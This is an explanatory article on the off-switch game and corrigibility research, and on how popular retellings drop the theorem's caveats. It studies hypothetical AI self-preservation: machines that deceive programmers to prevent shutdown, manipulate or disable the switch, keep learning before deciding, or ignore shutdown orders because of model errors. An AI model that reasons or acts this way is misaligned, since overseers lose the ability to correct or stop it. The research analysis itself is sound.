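# How popular books and explainers turned formal AI alignment results into slogans

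## What does it mean to turn a formal result into a slogan?

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people want from them. Part of it is mathematics. A researcher writes down a small model of a machine and a person, states some assumptions about both, and proves what the machine would choose. Few people outside the field read the proofs. They meet the results in popular books, lectures, videos and reviews, usually as a slogan: a short, memorable claim that stands in for a formal result or argument. One such slogan goes like this:

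> A machine that is unsure of its goal will let you switch it off.

The Roots of Progress' *Human Compatible*, a website's short note on the book of that name by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, comes close to it. Give an AI the purpose of achieving human goals, make it uncertain what those goals are, and it will ask what we want, defer to us and "even allow us to shut it down". The mathematics behind the claim comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper of which Russell is a co-author. With its conditions, their theorem goes roughly as follows:

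Suppose a robot's only aim is to do well by one particular human. It has one plan, which it can carry out, abandon by switching itself off, or announce and then wait. If it thinks the plan might be good or bad for her, and that she will stop it exactly when it is bad for her, then waiting has a higher expected utility than either alternative.

Every "suppose" introduces a qualification, or caveat, which is a condition, limit or statement of status without which the result does not hold or is weaker.

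### Agents, utilities and proofs

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, so the robot and the human are both agents. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is for someone. In the off-switch game, that person is the human. The plan's utility for her can be positive or negative, and switching the robot off has a utility of zero. The robot has only a range of guesses about the plan's utility, so it uses expected utility, which is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is.

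On page 198 of *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) describes a robot assistant, Robbie, who could book a woman named Harriet into an expensive hotel. The booking's net value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. Booking at once therefore has an expected utility of +10, the midpoint, and switching himself off has 0. If Robbie waits for Harriet's verdict, she has a 40 percent chance of disliking the plan and stopping him, for a value of 0, and a 60 percent chance of letting him go ahead, for an average value of +30. Waiting therefore has an expected utility of +18, which is higher than that of booking at once.

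A policy specifies what an agent does in each situation it could face. The figure of 18 depends on Harriet's policy, which is to stop Robbie if the hotel is bad for her and let him proceed otherwise.

In machine learning, the number to maximise is called the reward. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to situations or actions, and reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to make that number as large as possible over time. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the Go champions Lee Sedol and Ke Jie, received a reward of +1 for a win. Utility and reward are closely related, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use both words for the same quantity within a few lines.

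A theorem follows logically from assumptions, which the prover takes as true without proof. "The theorem is only as good as the assumptions that go into it," Russell writes on page 185. He compares this to structural engineering, where engineers do calculations that treat beams as perfectly rigid. No real beam is, but the calculations are useful as long as the beam bends only a little. On page 189 he says that his own chapter mostly assumes a rational human, which is a bit like assuming a rigid beam and "probably much worse", since people are not even close to rational.

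### Theorem, toy example, argument, hope

Popular writing about alignment tends to conflate four things of very different strength. Russell's chapter contains all four within sixteen pages, so it is a convenient place to distinguish them.

Russell gives the informal argument on page 197. Robbie cares only about what Harriet prefers, but he does not know what that is. Harriet does know, so if she switches him off, she does it to keep him from doing something wrong, and he has no reason to object. The argument is good, but a reader can easily miss how heavily it depends on Harriet knowing her own preferences. Russell acknowledges this assumption in parentheses with "or so we assume, in this simple case".

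The hotel booking is a toy example. It shows that waiting *can* be the best choice, but doesn't guarantee that it is in other cases. If the hotel's value ranged from +10 to +60 instead, waiting would have no advantage, because Harriet would never say no and Robbie would learn nothing by asking her.

A theorem covers every case of a stated kind. For example, Russell writes on page 199 that Robbie will prefer to let Harriet switch him off as long as he is not completely certain that he is about to do what she herself would do.

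A slogan can also express the hope that something similar to the formal result holds for real machines and real people. Russell calls a machine "provably beneficial" if a theorem shows that it leaves humans better off, given the theorem's assumptions. He uses the phrase as the title of the chapter and on the first page calls it "an aspiration rather than a promise". He would eventually like a theorem that holds however intelligent the machine becomes, but on page 188 he says that the field is a long way from proving anything of the kind for really intelligent machines in the real world.

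Research papers can reasonably express hopes too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that they *believe* their core insights carry over to more complicated situations, and they leave much for future work, including adding a second human and replacing the single decision with a series of them. It becomes a problem when a listener treats the hope as being as certain as the theorem.

### Five kinds of qualification

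Anyone comparing a source with its retelling needs a fixed list of things to check. Five kinds of qualification cover most of what a retelling can leave out of a formal result. The list below gives all five, with the first two filled in.

| Kind of qualification | In the theorem | In the slogan |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about the human | She lets the plan go ahead when it is good for her and stops it when it is bad | Nothing; "you" could be anyone |
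| Assumptions about the machine | It maximises her expected utility, and it thinks the plan could be good or bad for her | "Unsure of its goal" |
| Quantifiers ("all", "most", "some") | Every robot that meets these conditions, in this one game | "A machine", which sounds like any machine |
| The setting | One human, one robot, one decision, and no way to learn what she wants except from her choice | Nothing |
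| Status | A proof for the model, an expectation beyond it | "Will" |

Shortening a formal result does harm only if the listener ends up believing something the theorem does not support. For example, "The Off-Switch Game" sets the value of switching off at zero, but a summary can safely omit this because the zero is only a reference point.

By that test, the most serious omission is the assumption that the human is rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a "strong assumption" and give a section of the paper to what happens without it. If the human is unreliable enough and the robot is confident enough in its plan, the robot does better by ignoring her.

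The condition on the machine survives in part. "Unsure of its goal" is the right idea but too broad. A robot that wonders whether its plan is worth a little or a lot to the human is unsure, and still gains nothing by waiting, because its doubt never extends to the plan's being bad for her. Nor does the slogan contain any hint that the goal in question is *hers*. A machine that hesitates between two aims of its own falls outside the theorem altogether. (The Roots of Progress does keep this condition, so a summary of two sentences has room for it.)

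The word "will" in the slogan leaves out a long step. The theorem concerns an incentive, namely which of three options has the highest expected utility for an agent with certain beliefs. It shows what a machine will do only if someone builds one that has those beliefs and actually chooses by expected utility.

### From paper to summary

Three books brought this material to a wide readership. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, appeared before the off-switch theorem and made a general case for the danger that the theorem addresses. The best-known form of that case is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would share subgoals such as staying in operation and gaining resources. In *Human Compatible*, Russell explains his field's results, including his own, to what the preface calls "a general audience", though he also hopes to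 persuade specialists. *The Alignment Problem* (2020), by Brian Christian, tells the story of the research through the people who do it, including their attempts to have machines infer people's goals from their behavior.

A result goes from a research paper into a book, from there into lectures and online videos, and from all of these into reviews and summaries. People leave things out at each stage for different reasons, some of them mundane. According to a blogger's partial transcript of a talk, New Savanna's *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023), Russell skipped the off-switch proof "in the interest of time". Among the reviews and summaries, Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) recounted *Human Compatible* for blog readers, Steven Poole did the same for readers of *The Spectator*, and Rohin Shah condensed it in a newsletter on alignment research.

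Caveats are lost unevenly between the paper and the slogan. The steps do not follow in order of date. Russell (2017) presented the theorem on workshop slides two years before his book came out. People can also skip steps. Shah summarised several of the papers behind the book along with the book itself, so he had the chance to restore a caveat that someone else had dropped.

### What happens to hedges

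The same thing has happened in other sciences. *Accommodating Science* (Fahnestock, 1986) compares research reports from the journal *Science* with notices of the same research in a popular magazine from the same publisher. One report described a newly discovered bee that eats carrion and has lost the structures for carrying pollen. The magazine called it "the only species that cannot carry pollen", although the discoverer had made no claim about undiscovered species. He had also written that the bees "appear" to break down flesh with a secretion, and that his observations suggested they pass the food on to nest mates. The magazine stated both as fact. Of the five kinds of change, adding "only" is a change of quantifier and dropping "appear" is a change of status.

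Fahnestock also traced a more consequential example, a 1980 report by the psychologists Benbow and Stanley on boys' and girls' achievement in mathematics. They wrote "We favor the hypothesis that" the difference in achievement results from superior male ability, and added that their data fitted numerous other explanations. *Newsweek* cut the words "We favor the hypothesis that" and printed the rest of the sentence as their conclusion.

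Fahnestock attributes the loss of hedges mainly to the different purposes of research reports and popular articles, not to careless journalists. A research report has to convince readers who know enough to object, and hedges protect its author. A popular article celebrates a finding and has to tell readers outright why they should care, either because the finding is marvellous or because it will be useful. Doubts make a finding harder to celebrate, though her method could not settle whether they would actually turn a general audience away. Researchers respond to the same pressure. In an interview about hibernating bears, a study's principal author asserted that the animals turn urea, a waste product, into protein, a claim that does not appear in his research report. This matters for the off-switch result because Russell is both an author of the theorem and its chief populariser, so a caveat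 can be lost even when he explains the result himself. Fahnestock also suspected that abstracts and summaries, which are only supposed to condense, distort their originals.

Her study is a limited guide to alignment. She selected her pairs and called the work preliminary, so it shows how hedges disappear but not how often. Her cases are also observations, while the alignment results are proofs, which makes dropping a qualifier worse in the alignment case. "Appears" indicates how sure a scientist is, so the claim about the bees may still be true without it. But the condition "if the human is rational" is part of the theorem, and removing it leaves a different claim, which in this case the paper's later sections contradict.

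Fahnestock tried a five-step scale of certainty, borrowed from the sociologists Bruno Latour and Steven Woolgar, but warned that it might lend the exercise a "specious rigor". Certainty depends on context as well as wording. When Watson and Crick ended their first paper on DNA with a coy remark about a possible copying mechanism, biologists immediately understood how large a claim it was. The same warning applies to the five kinds of qualification. A specialist who sees the word "theorem" on a slide will mentally add "in this model", but someone at a public lecture has no reason to do so.

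### A faulty model or a faulty retelling

A claim can mislead even when it includes every condition of the formal result. A reviewer could repeat all the conditions of the off-switch theorem, including the rational human, and readers would know exactly what was proved. The theorem may still be a poor guide to a household robot, because the people who live with the robot are not rational in the way the theorem assumes. Russell gives an example from computer security on page 187. Engineers can prove that a system for sending passwords is secure, and an attacker can still recover the password by listening to the keyboard. The proof is correct, but it treats a physical process as purely digital.

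*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes a related fault, the "formalism trap". Designers fall into it when they expect a mathematical definition to capture the full meaning of a social concept such as fairness, which depends on procedure and context and is open to dispute.

Critics of the slogans easily mix up complaints about a model with complaints about how it was retold. "People are not rational" is an objection to the off-switch model. Russell grants this objection, and researchers can address it by changing the model's assumptions. "Nobody told me that the theorem assumed a rational person" is an objection to the retelling, which a writer can fix by restoring the missing condition. That objection would stand even if the model were excellent.

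## What does the off-switch theorem prove?

The off-switch game was the second attempt at a problem that Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had failed to solve in *Corrigibility*. They looked for a utility function that would make a machine shut down when its programmers press a button. They call a machine "corrigible" if it tolerates or helps with this kind of correction. The utility function is hard to find because almost any goal is easier to achieve by staying on, so a machine that maximises expected utility has a reason to keep people away from the button.

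"Corrigibility" (2015) lists five requirements that a machine with a shutdown button should meet at once. The machine should shut down when someone presses the button. It should not prevent the press or cause it. It should build other machines only if they obey the button too. Otherwise, it should do its normal task.

Soares and colleagues prove that rewarding the machine for shutting down after a press can go wrong in two directions. If the reward is too small, the machine will give up some utility to prevent the press, for instance by deceiving the programmers. If it is too large, the machine will try to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm them. A more careful version, utility indifference, adjusts the reward so that the machine expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed. That machine does shut down on command, but it will not give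 up even a tiny amount of utility to keep the button working. If it writes the software for a building site's heavy machinery, it has no incentive to make the machinery stop when the button is pressed.

The machine also has an incentive to manipulate the button. In one example, it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if the coin lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. Building a small arm that presses the button on tails raises that to 10. This is because the compensation for a press equals what the machine expects when the button isn't pressed. With the arm in place, the button is left unpressed only after heads, so the machine gets 10 either way.

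In this setup, a press is an event with a payoff and carries no information about whether the machine's goal was the right one. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues trace the problem to timing in *The Off Switch*, a set of slides on their own approach. Someone installs an off switch because she doesn't yet know whether she will want to use it. But a fixed reward function already ranks "on" above "off" or the reverse, so she has to decide in advance. The robot then either resists the switch or switches itself off.

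### The game

*The Off-Switch Game*, a 2016 preprint that appeared at a major AI conference in 2017, has two players, a human and a robot, and one possible plan. Let U be what the plan is worth to the human. She knows U but cannot simply write down her utility function for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over what U might be. The robot moves first. Both players receive the same payoff, namely the human's utility:

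| Robot's move | If the human would stop the plan | If she would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Announce the plan and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The middle row is deference, the robot's choice to wait and let the human approve or stop its plan. The off-switch game is a small example of an assistance game, a model in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences without knowing them at first. Assistance games were originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

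The result depends on how the human decides whether to press the switch. If she presses it at random, with a fixed probability that doesn't depend on U, deferring gives the robot a weighted average of the value of acting and the value of being off. That average can't exceed the higher of the two values, so the robot is at best indifferent to deferring, which is roughly the result Soares and colleagues had reached. If she instead stops the plan exactly when U is negative, her press is evidence about the plan, and a robot that cares about her utility has a reason to want that evidence.

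### Why deferring comes out ahead

Acting at once is worth E[U], the expected value of U, and switching off is worth 0. A robot that defers to a rational human gets U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Whatever U turns out to be, the larger of U and 0 is at least as big as U and at least as big as 0. Averaging preserves that order, so:

> E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

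Deferring is therefore never worse than the better of the two alternatives. It is strictly better only if the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. Deferring improves on acting by avoiding the losses from plans with negative U, and on switching off by gaining the benefits of plans with positive U. The robot's incentive to defer is the smaller of these two gains.

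In Russell's hotel example, booking at once was worth 10 to Robbie and waiting was worth 18. The good part of the range, from 0 to +60, has an average of 30 and contributes 0.6 × 30 = 18 to his expected utility. The bad part, from −40 to 0, has an average of −20 and contributes 0.4 × −20 = −8. Robbie gets both parts if he books at once. If he defers, Harriet vetoes the bad outcomes, so he keeps the 18 and avoids the −8. The 8 points he gains by deferring are the expected harm that her veto prevents.

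A positive incentive can still be very small. If the range ran from −1 to +99, Robbie would be 99 percent sure that Harriet wanted the hotel. Booking at once would be worth 49 and deferring would be worth 49.005. The theorem still holds, but the 0.005 margin would vanish if Harriet minded the interruption even slightly. The same pattern appears in the paper when the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. The incentive falls towards zero as the robot becomes more certain, and shrinks as the plan's expected value moves away from zero.

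### A theorem about free information

The paper describes this reasoning as exactly analogous to an older theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967. Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) sets out the proof and traces the idea back through L. J. Savage and Hosiasson to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

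Good's agent can choose an act now, or make an observation first, at no loss, and choose afterwards. If it chooses now, it must pick one act for every possible result, whereas observing first lets it pick the best act for each. Observing first cannot be worse on average, because the agent could still pick the same act whatever it sees, and it is strictly better unless one act is best for every result. In the hotel example, the observation is Harriet's answer. After a yes, the best act is to book, which contributes 18, and after a no, the best act is to switch off, which contributes 0. The total is 18, compared with the 10 Robbie gets from the best act chosen without her answer.

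In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out the assumptions behind Good's proof. The observation must be free, and making it must not change the facts. Skyrms illustrates a violation of the second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is. The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. A "compulsive loser", who learns the right thing and then picks the worst act available, has no reason to value information.

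That last condition separates the off-switch game from Good's setting. Good's agent sees the evidence and then decides for itself, so it can give little weight to evidence it knows is unreliable. The robot in the off-switch game hands the decision to Harriet and must accept her answer even when she is wrong. This makes no difference if she is rational, because she does exactly what a fully informed robot would have done. But deferring to an unreliable human can be worth less than acting, whereas in Good's setting, looking at free information before acting is never worth less than acting without it.

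### When the human makes mistakes

In the hotel example, Robbie does better to book without asking if Harriet gives the right answer less than about 69 percent of the time. This assumes she is equally reliable however much is at stake. Deferring to her is worth 18 on average when she is right and −8 when she is wrong, because she then turns down the good hotels and approves the bad ones. If she flips a coin, deferring is worth 5, half as much as booking without asking.

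*The Off-Switch Game* makes the point with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows very well what it is supposed to do, and the toddler is in no position to judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch. For the mathematics, the paper assumes a human who sometimes errs, mostly when little is at stake, and a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to defer is then the difference between two quantities:

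> σ² × (how steeply her chance of approving rises with U) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess)

The first quantity is large when the robot is very unsure and the human's approval closely tracks the plan's value. The second is the loss the robot would expect if her interventions were random. The robot defers when the first outweighs the second. As σ² shrinks to zero, only the loss remains, so a robot that is certain of U finds deferring optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. According to the slides, this means that the less rational the human is, the more uncertain the robot must be to keep deferring.

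An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but the paper also gives a reason not to make robots as uncertain as possible. It describes a designer who builds a robot for an unknown customer, using market research as the prior, and lets the robot take a noisy reading of what this customer wants. Programming the robot to treat the reading as noisier than it is would strengthen its incentive to defer, but the robot would make worse use of its information about the customer, and she would get less value from it. The value is highest when the robot is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. Extra deference reduces this value even more when the robot has four or eight possible plans instead of one.

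### What the proof assumes

The full result, in which deferring is strictly the best move and the human really is better off for it, depends on all of these assumptions:

- The human is rational and knows what the plan is worth to her. She stops it exactly when U is negative.
- The robot's only goal is her utility, and it always takes the option with the highest expected utility.
- The robot interprets her choice correctly. It knows that she stops only bad plans, so it treats a press as evidence about U and not as a malfunction.
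- Communication is free and honest. The human learns what the plan is, the robot does what it announced, and a plan she approves is worth as much as the same plan without asking. In the hotel example, an interruption that cost Harriet more than 8 would make asking a mistake.
- There is only one decision. The robot has no second move and no chance to build another machine, so the requirement that successors also obey the button never comes up.
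- The switch works, and "off" is a single, well-defined outcome. Soares and colleagues point out that a machine halfway through constructing a building may have no obvious safe way to stop.
- The robot's prior includes the truth. Part of the theorem survives without this, because deferring to a rational human is never worse than acting, whatever U turns out to be. But a robot that wrongly rules out the plan's being bad is indifferent between asking and going ahead, so nothing in its incentives protects her.
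- Her choice is the robot's only source of information about U. The paper names this as an important limitation. If the robot could learn about U in some other way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

### "Only if it is uncertain"

In the game with a rational human, the robot strictly prefers to defer exactly when it thinks the plan could be either good or bad for her. A robot that knows U for certain does equally well by deferring as by its best alternative, so it has no reason to disable the switch. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for a strict preference to defer, but the theorem doesn't show that a machine will let people switch it off *only* if it is uncertain about what they want.

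The robot may also be unsure of U, the value of a plan, because it is missing a fact, even if it knows what the human wants. Robbie could know Harriet's tastes perfectly but not know that her meeting has moved to another city. The paper makes a similar point in a footnote. A robot that knows the human's utility function exactly may still pick a plan that she knows to be disastrous.

Outside the game, "only if" is false. The indifferent machine that Soares and colleagues analysed has no doubt about its utility function, yet it shuts down when someone presses the button. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes AIs that seek to be shut down. Soares and colleagues had warned that such machines would manipulate people into pressing the button, but the paper argues that its proposal can overcome this problem. Either design could be a bad idea for other reasons, but both give a machine a reason to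 accept shutdown that doesn't depend on uncertainty about human goals.

The "if" half does not hold for machines in general either. Soares and colleagues had already considered and rejected uncertainty about the utility function as a solution to their problem. In an example they call overly simplistic, a machine has to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, and its programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The machine is uncertain about many things, such as whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging people. The off-switch game excludes this machine by assumption, because its robot aims at the human's own utility, and a rational human who presses the switch shows that the robot's plan would lower that utility.

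## When does an uncertain machine stop deferring?

The off-switch theorem assumes that a robot can consult a person without lowering her utility, and that she always answers correctly. If asking does lower her utility, or she sometimes answers wrongly, the robot may serve her better by going ahead without asking, even when it is unsure about the plan and its only objective is her utility. Several later papers, including two that share authors with the original, show when asking stops being worthwhile.

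### Costly questions and wrong answers

Robbie gains 8 points by asking Harriet about the hotel if she always answers correctly and doesn't mind being asked. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, deferring is worth 18 × (1 − e) − 8 × e, or 18 − 26e. That drops below the 10 points from booking at once when e passes 8/26, about 31 percent. Interrupting her also reduces the gain, so if Harriet is wrong a tenth of the time, Robbie should ask only if the interruption takes away less than 5.4 points.

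*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) reworks the example with a more confident robot, which thinks the hotel could be worth anything from −10 to +90. Deferring is now worth 40.5 − 41e and booking is worth 40, so Robbie stops asking once Harriet is wrong more than about 1.2 percent of the time. The table adds an even more confident robot, whose range is −1 to +99.

| Robbie's range for the hotel's value | Chance it is bad for Harriet | Booking at once | Deferring, if she is always right | Highest cost of asking he should accept | Highest error rate he should accept |
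|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 40% | 10 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| −10 to +90 | 10% | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to +99 | 1% | 49 | 49.005 | 0.005 | 0.01% |

The tolerance for Harriet's errors falls so quickly because Robbie's growing confidence both lowers the expected harm from bad hotels, B, and raises the expected benefit from good ones, G. He should defer only while her error rate is below B/(B + G). Between the first row and the second, B falls from 8 to 0.5 because he expects bad hotels to be both rarer and less bad, while G, the benefit she could lose by wrongly refusing, rises from 18 to 40.5.

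Of a hundred hotels from the second row, ninety are good, worth 45 on average, and ten are bad, worth −5. If Harriet is wrong 2 percent of the time, she correctly refuses 9.8 of the bad ones, which saves 49 points, and wrongly refuses 1.8 of the good ones, which loses 81. About five out of six of her refusals are correct, but Robbie still does better by ignoring all of them. Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, however small, a robot that is confident enough will go ahead without her.

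These sums assume that Harriet is equally likely to make either kind of mistake. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) drop that assumption and the original paper's bell-curve beliefs, allowing the robot any beliefs and the human any pattern of error. They find that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the chance that the plan is good, the average value of good plans, the average value of bad plans, and the chances that the human decides correctly about a good plan and about a bad one. The robot prefers acting to asking when the benefit it expects the human to lose by refusing good plans exceeds the harm it expects her to prevent by refusing bad ones.

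If Harriet catches every bad hotel, the Robbie in the first row stops asking once she also refuses more than 44 percent of the good ones, and the Robbie in the second row stops at about 1.2 percent. If she never refuses a good hotel, both keep asking as long as she catches some of the bad ones. So a robot can stop deferring to an overcautious person but keep deferring to a careless one, although its deference helps her less the more bad choices she lets through.

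### Obeying someone who makes mistakes

In the off-switch game, the robot must choose whether to defer before it hears the human's answer. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, 2017) studies a robot that hears an order first and then decides whether to follow it. Its motivating example is a self-driving car, which should certainly yield to an owner who takes over because the car is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident.

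In their model, the human gives an order in every round. The robot uses the orders to estimate her preferences through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. It then does whatever is best according to the estimate. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If she isn't, a robot that interprets her orders will on average do at least as well as one that follows them to the letter, and in the long run better. The less rational she is, the more she eventually gains from the robot's independence, but the gain takes longer to arrive because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants.

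In their simulations, the robot obeys steadily less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that really are best for her. This happens without any malfunction. The robot obeyed at first because it knew little, and it learned from each order, so it had less reason to obey the next one.

### When the robot and the human see different things

A robot may also have reason not to ask the human, even when she is perfectly rational and asking is free. In the original game, Harriet, the human, has all the information that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a 2025 conference paper by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, again including Russell, lets each side see something the other cannot. It keeps human feedback free because Freedman and Gleave had shown in 2022 that the original game's main results depend on that assumption.

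Their example is a user who wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that is compatible with only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
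| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user on version 1.0 expects an average of −1 and refuses, while a user on version 2.0 expects an average of +2 and approves. The pair's average over the four combinations is 1. They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user then knows that any question is about modern code, so she refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, and the average rises to 1.75. In the best joint plan, the assistant acts without asking a rational user half the time. If it could tell her which code it had written, she would approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and it could always defer.

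Giving the human more information does not reliably make the assistant defer more, either. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best plan has the assistant ask every time if the user can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, the best plan has it run one type of code without asking. She can then allow the code in every case except the one that loses 5 points, but only if she can tell from being asked which type of code is waiting. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such situations come up in practice.

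### A robot that would rather not know

Neth also questions whether real robots would meet the conditions of Good's result on free information. A robot might follow a decision theory that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, such as philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, instead of maximising expected utility. Such a robot may turn down free evidence because the evidence could mislead it. An agent that works with ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones may also turn it down. Neth argues that designers might want such agents because many people are sensitive to risk and would like a machine to respect that.

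A sufficiently advanced robot would presumably also know that it can update incorrectly, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general and a physical system's reasoning can go wrong. If it gives some probability to misusing what it learns, it will in some situations rationally prefer not to learn.

These two objections are weaker in the original game than they first appear. Deferring to a rational Harriet is never worse than the alternatives, so even a robot that plans for the worst case loses nothing by deferring. Her decision also takes effect directly, so the right thing happens even if Robbie updates incorrectly. The objections matter if her answers can mislead him, or if he makes the final decision himself after hearing them.

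The robot can easily get misleading answers, because it may mishear and because people lie about their preferences, sometimes to themselves. Neth considers whether designers could prevent this problem by building a robot that assumes nobody misleads it. Such a robot would understand human psychology poorly and do badly at many tasks that require this understanding, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy, so it seems unlikely that anyone would use it for important work.

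### Mistakes in the robot's own model

So far, the robot has known how often Harriet errs, and its range of guesses about her preferences has included the truth. The results change considerably if the robot's model is misspecified, meaning that it rules out the truth in advance, so more data cannot lead the robot to it.

Milli and colleagues test this by describing each possible action with a list of features and making the human's reward a weighted sum of them. A robot missing some of the features she cares about obeys her less than it should, and can do worse for her than a robot that follows every order. As the paper puts it, "The autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret." In the hotel case, if Robbie's model covers price and location but not noise, and Harriet refuses a cheap, central hotel because it is loud, his model treats her refusal as a mistake. Extra features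 that she doesn't care about are much less harmful. They make the robot more obedient than it needs to be, but it still learns what she wants in the end.

The paper also proposes a way to detect features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys its first several orders (ten in the simulation) unconditionally, while checking how often its model would have led it to follow each order if that order had been its first. A robot that adopts whichever preferences best explain the order should almost always agree with a first order. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying.

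*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that this test can miss a different mistake. If the robot's model treats two actions as one, the robot may carry out the worse action whenever it decides to perform that single action. Each time it sees the human choose the better action, it counts its prediction as correct, so it passes the test and then does the worse action indefinitely. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every instruction to shut down.

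The only error in Carey's main example is a flipped sign. A human has one of two equally likely types of preference. A safe plan is worth 1 to both types, and a risky plan is worth 2 to one and −50 to the other. The robot doesn't know her type, which is the kind of uncertainty the off-switch approach calls for. In nine cases out of ten, it has the right formula for turning her type into a reward. In the tenth, a programmer has made the sign error, and the robot computes +54 where it should compute −50. The robot's uncertainty doesn't include the possibility that the formula is wrong.

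The faulty robot prefers the risky plan because it thinks the plan is good for the human whichever type she is. It therefore carries on even if her order to shut down reveals her type. This happens in 5 percent of all cases and lowers her average score by 2.5 points, which she can't make up in the other cases because the most she can win is 2.

With dedicated code that forces a shutdown on command, the human can order the safe plan, shut the robot down if it disobeys, and expect 0.9 points on average. The benefit disappears if the robot can find a way around the switch. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly, which earns nothing. Compensating it for what it loses, as in the utility indifference scheme that Soares and colleagues analysed, works if avoiding the switch would leave the robot worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings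 even a trivial gain.

Carey chose the 10 percent and the −50 to make the failure vivid, so the example doesn't indicate how likely such errors are. The underlying criticism is stronger, because people want an off switch in case the design is flawed, and the theorem assumes that the robot's prior and reward formula are correct. Carey concludes that such theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button" and would prefer a small, separate shutdown module whose code engineers could verify and which the rest of the system has no incentive to remove.

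### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of "Corrigibility" (2015), thinks that a machine's uncertainty fails as a basis for shutdown even if the machine has no bugs. The argument appears in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The article begins by accepting the case for deference.

Suppose an AI has three guesses about what it should maximise, and it believes that humans know which one is right. It starts acting on the guess it considers most likely, and its programmers try to switch it off. Their attempt is good evidence that this guess is wrong. The AI could gamble on one of the other two guesses or compromise between them, but a compromise may be poor by the standards of both. It should let the programmers switch it off, because humans will then pursue the correct goal themselves.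 They may be less capable than the AI, but if they do the job competently, the result will be better than if the AI brilliantly pursues a goal that may be wrong.

The AI can also avoid being shut down, keep watching people until it has worked out which guess is right, and then pursue that goal with its full ability. By its own estimate, this is better than every other option on the list. Once it has "fully updated" on the available evidence, it has no further reason to defer. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is still unsure.

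In the hotel example, deferring to a Harriet who is wrong a tenth of the time is worth 15.4 to Robbie. If he could disable the switch and learn her tastes perfectly from her past bookings, he would get the full 18. The two options would tie if Harriet never erred. Robbie faces only one decision in this example, but a robot that expects a long series of decisions would give up all its later opportunities by accepting a shutdown now.

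The obvious repair, making the AI believe that it cannot learn the right answer by watching people, fails because it removes the AI's reason to defer. The AI deferred only because it thought that human behaviour tracks the right answer, and it can learn from any behaviour that does. If nothing it could observe would ever settle the question, the AI will average over its remaining uncertainty and act as though it had a fixed goal, which gives it the usual reasons to avoid being switched off.

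None of this would be alarming if the machine learned the right goal. The objection assumes that it won't, while the off-switch game assumes that it will. But *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls getting an AI to optimise a human's utility in the first place "a difficult open problem".

### Russell's reply and Yudkowsky's answer

The blogger Scott Alexander tried to explain the objection in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) and printed comments from both men. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley.) Alexander's example is an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour and will learn it from people, but it is certain that it should make paperclips.

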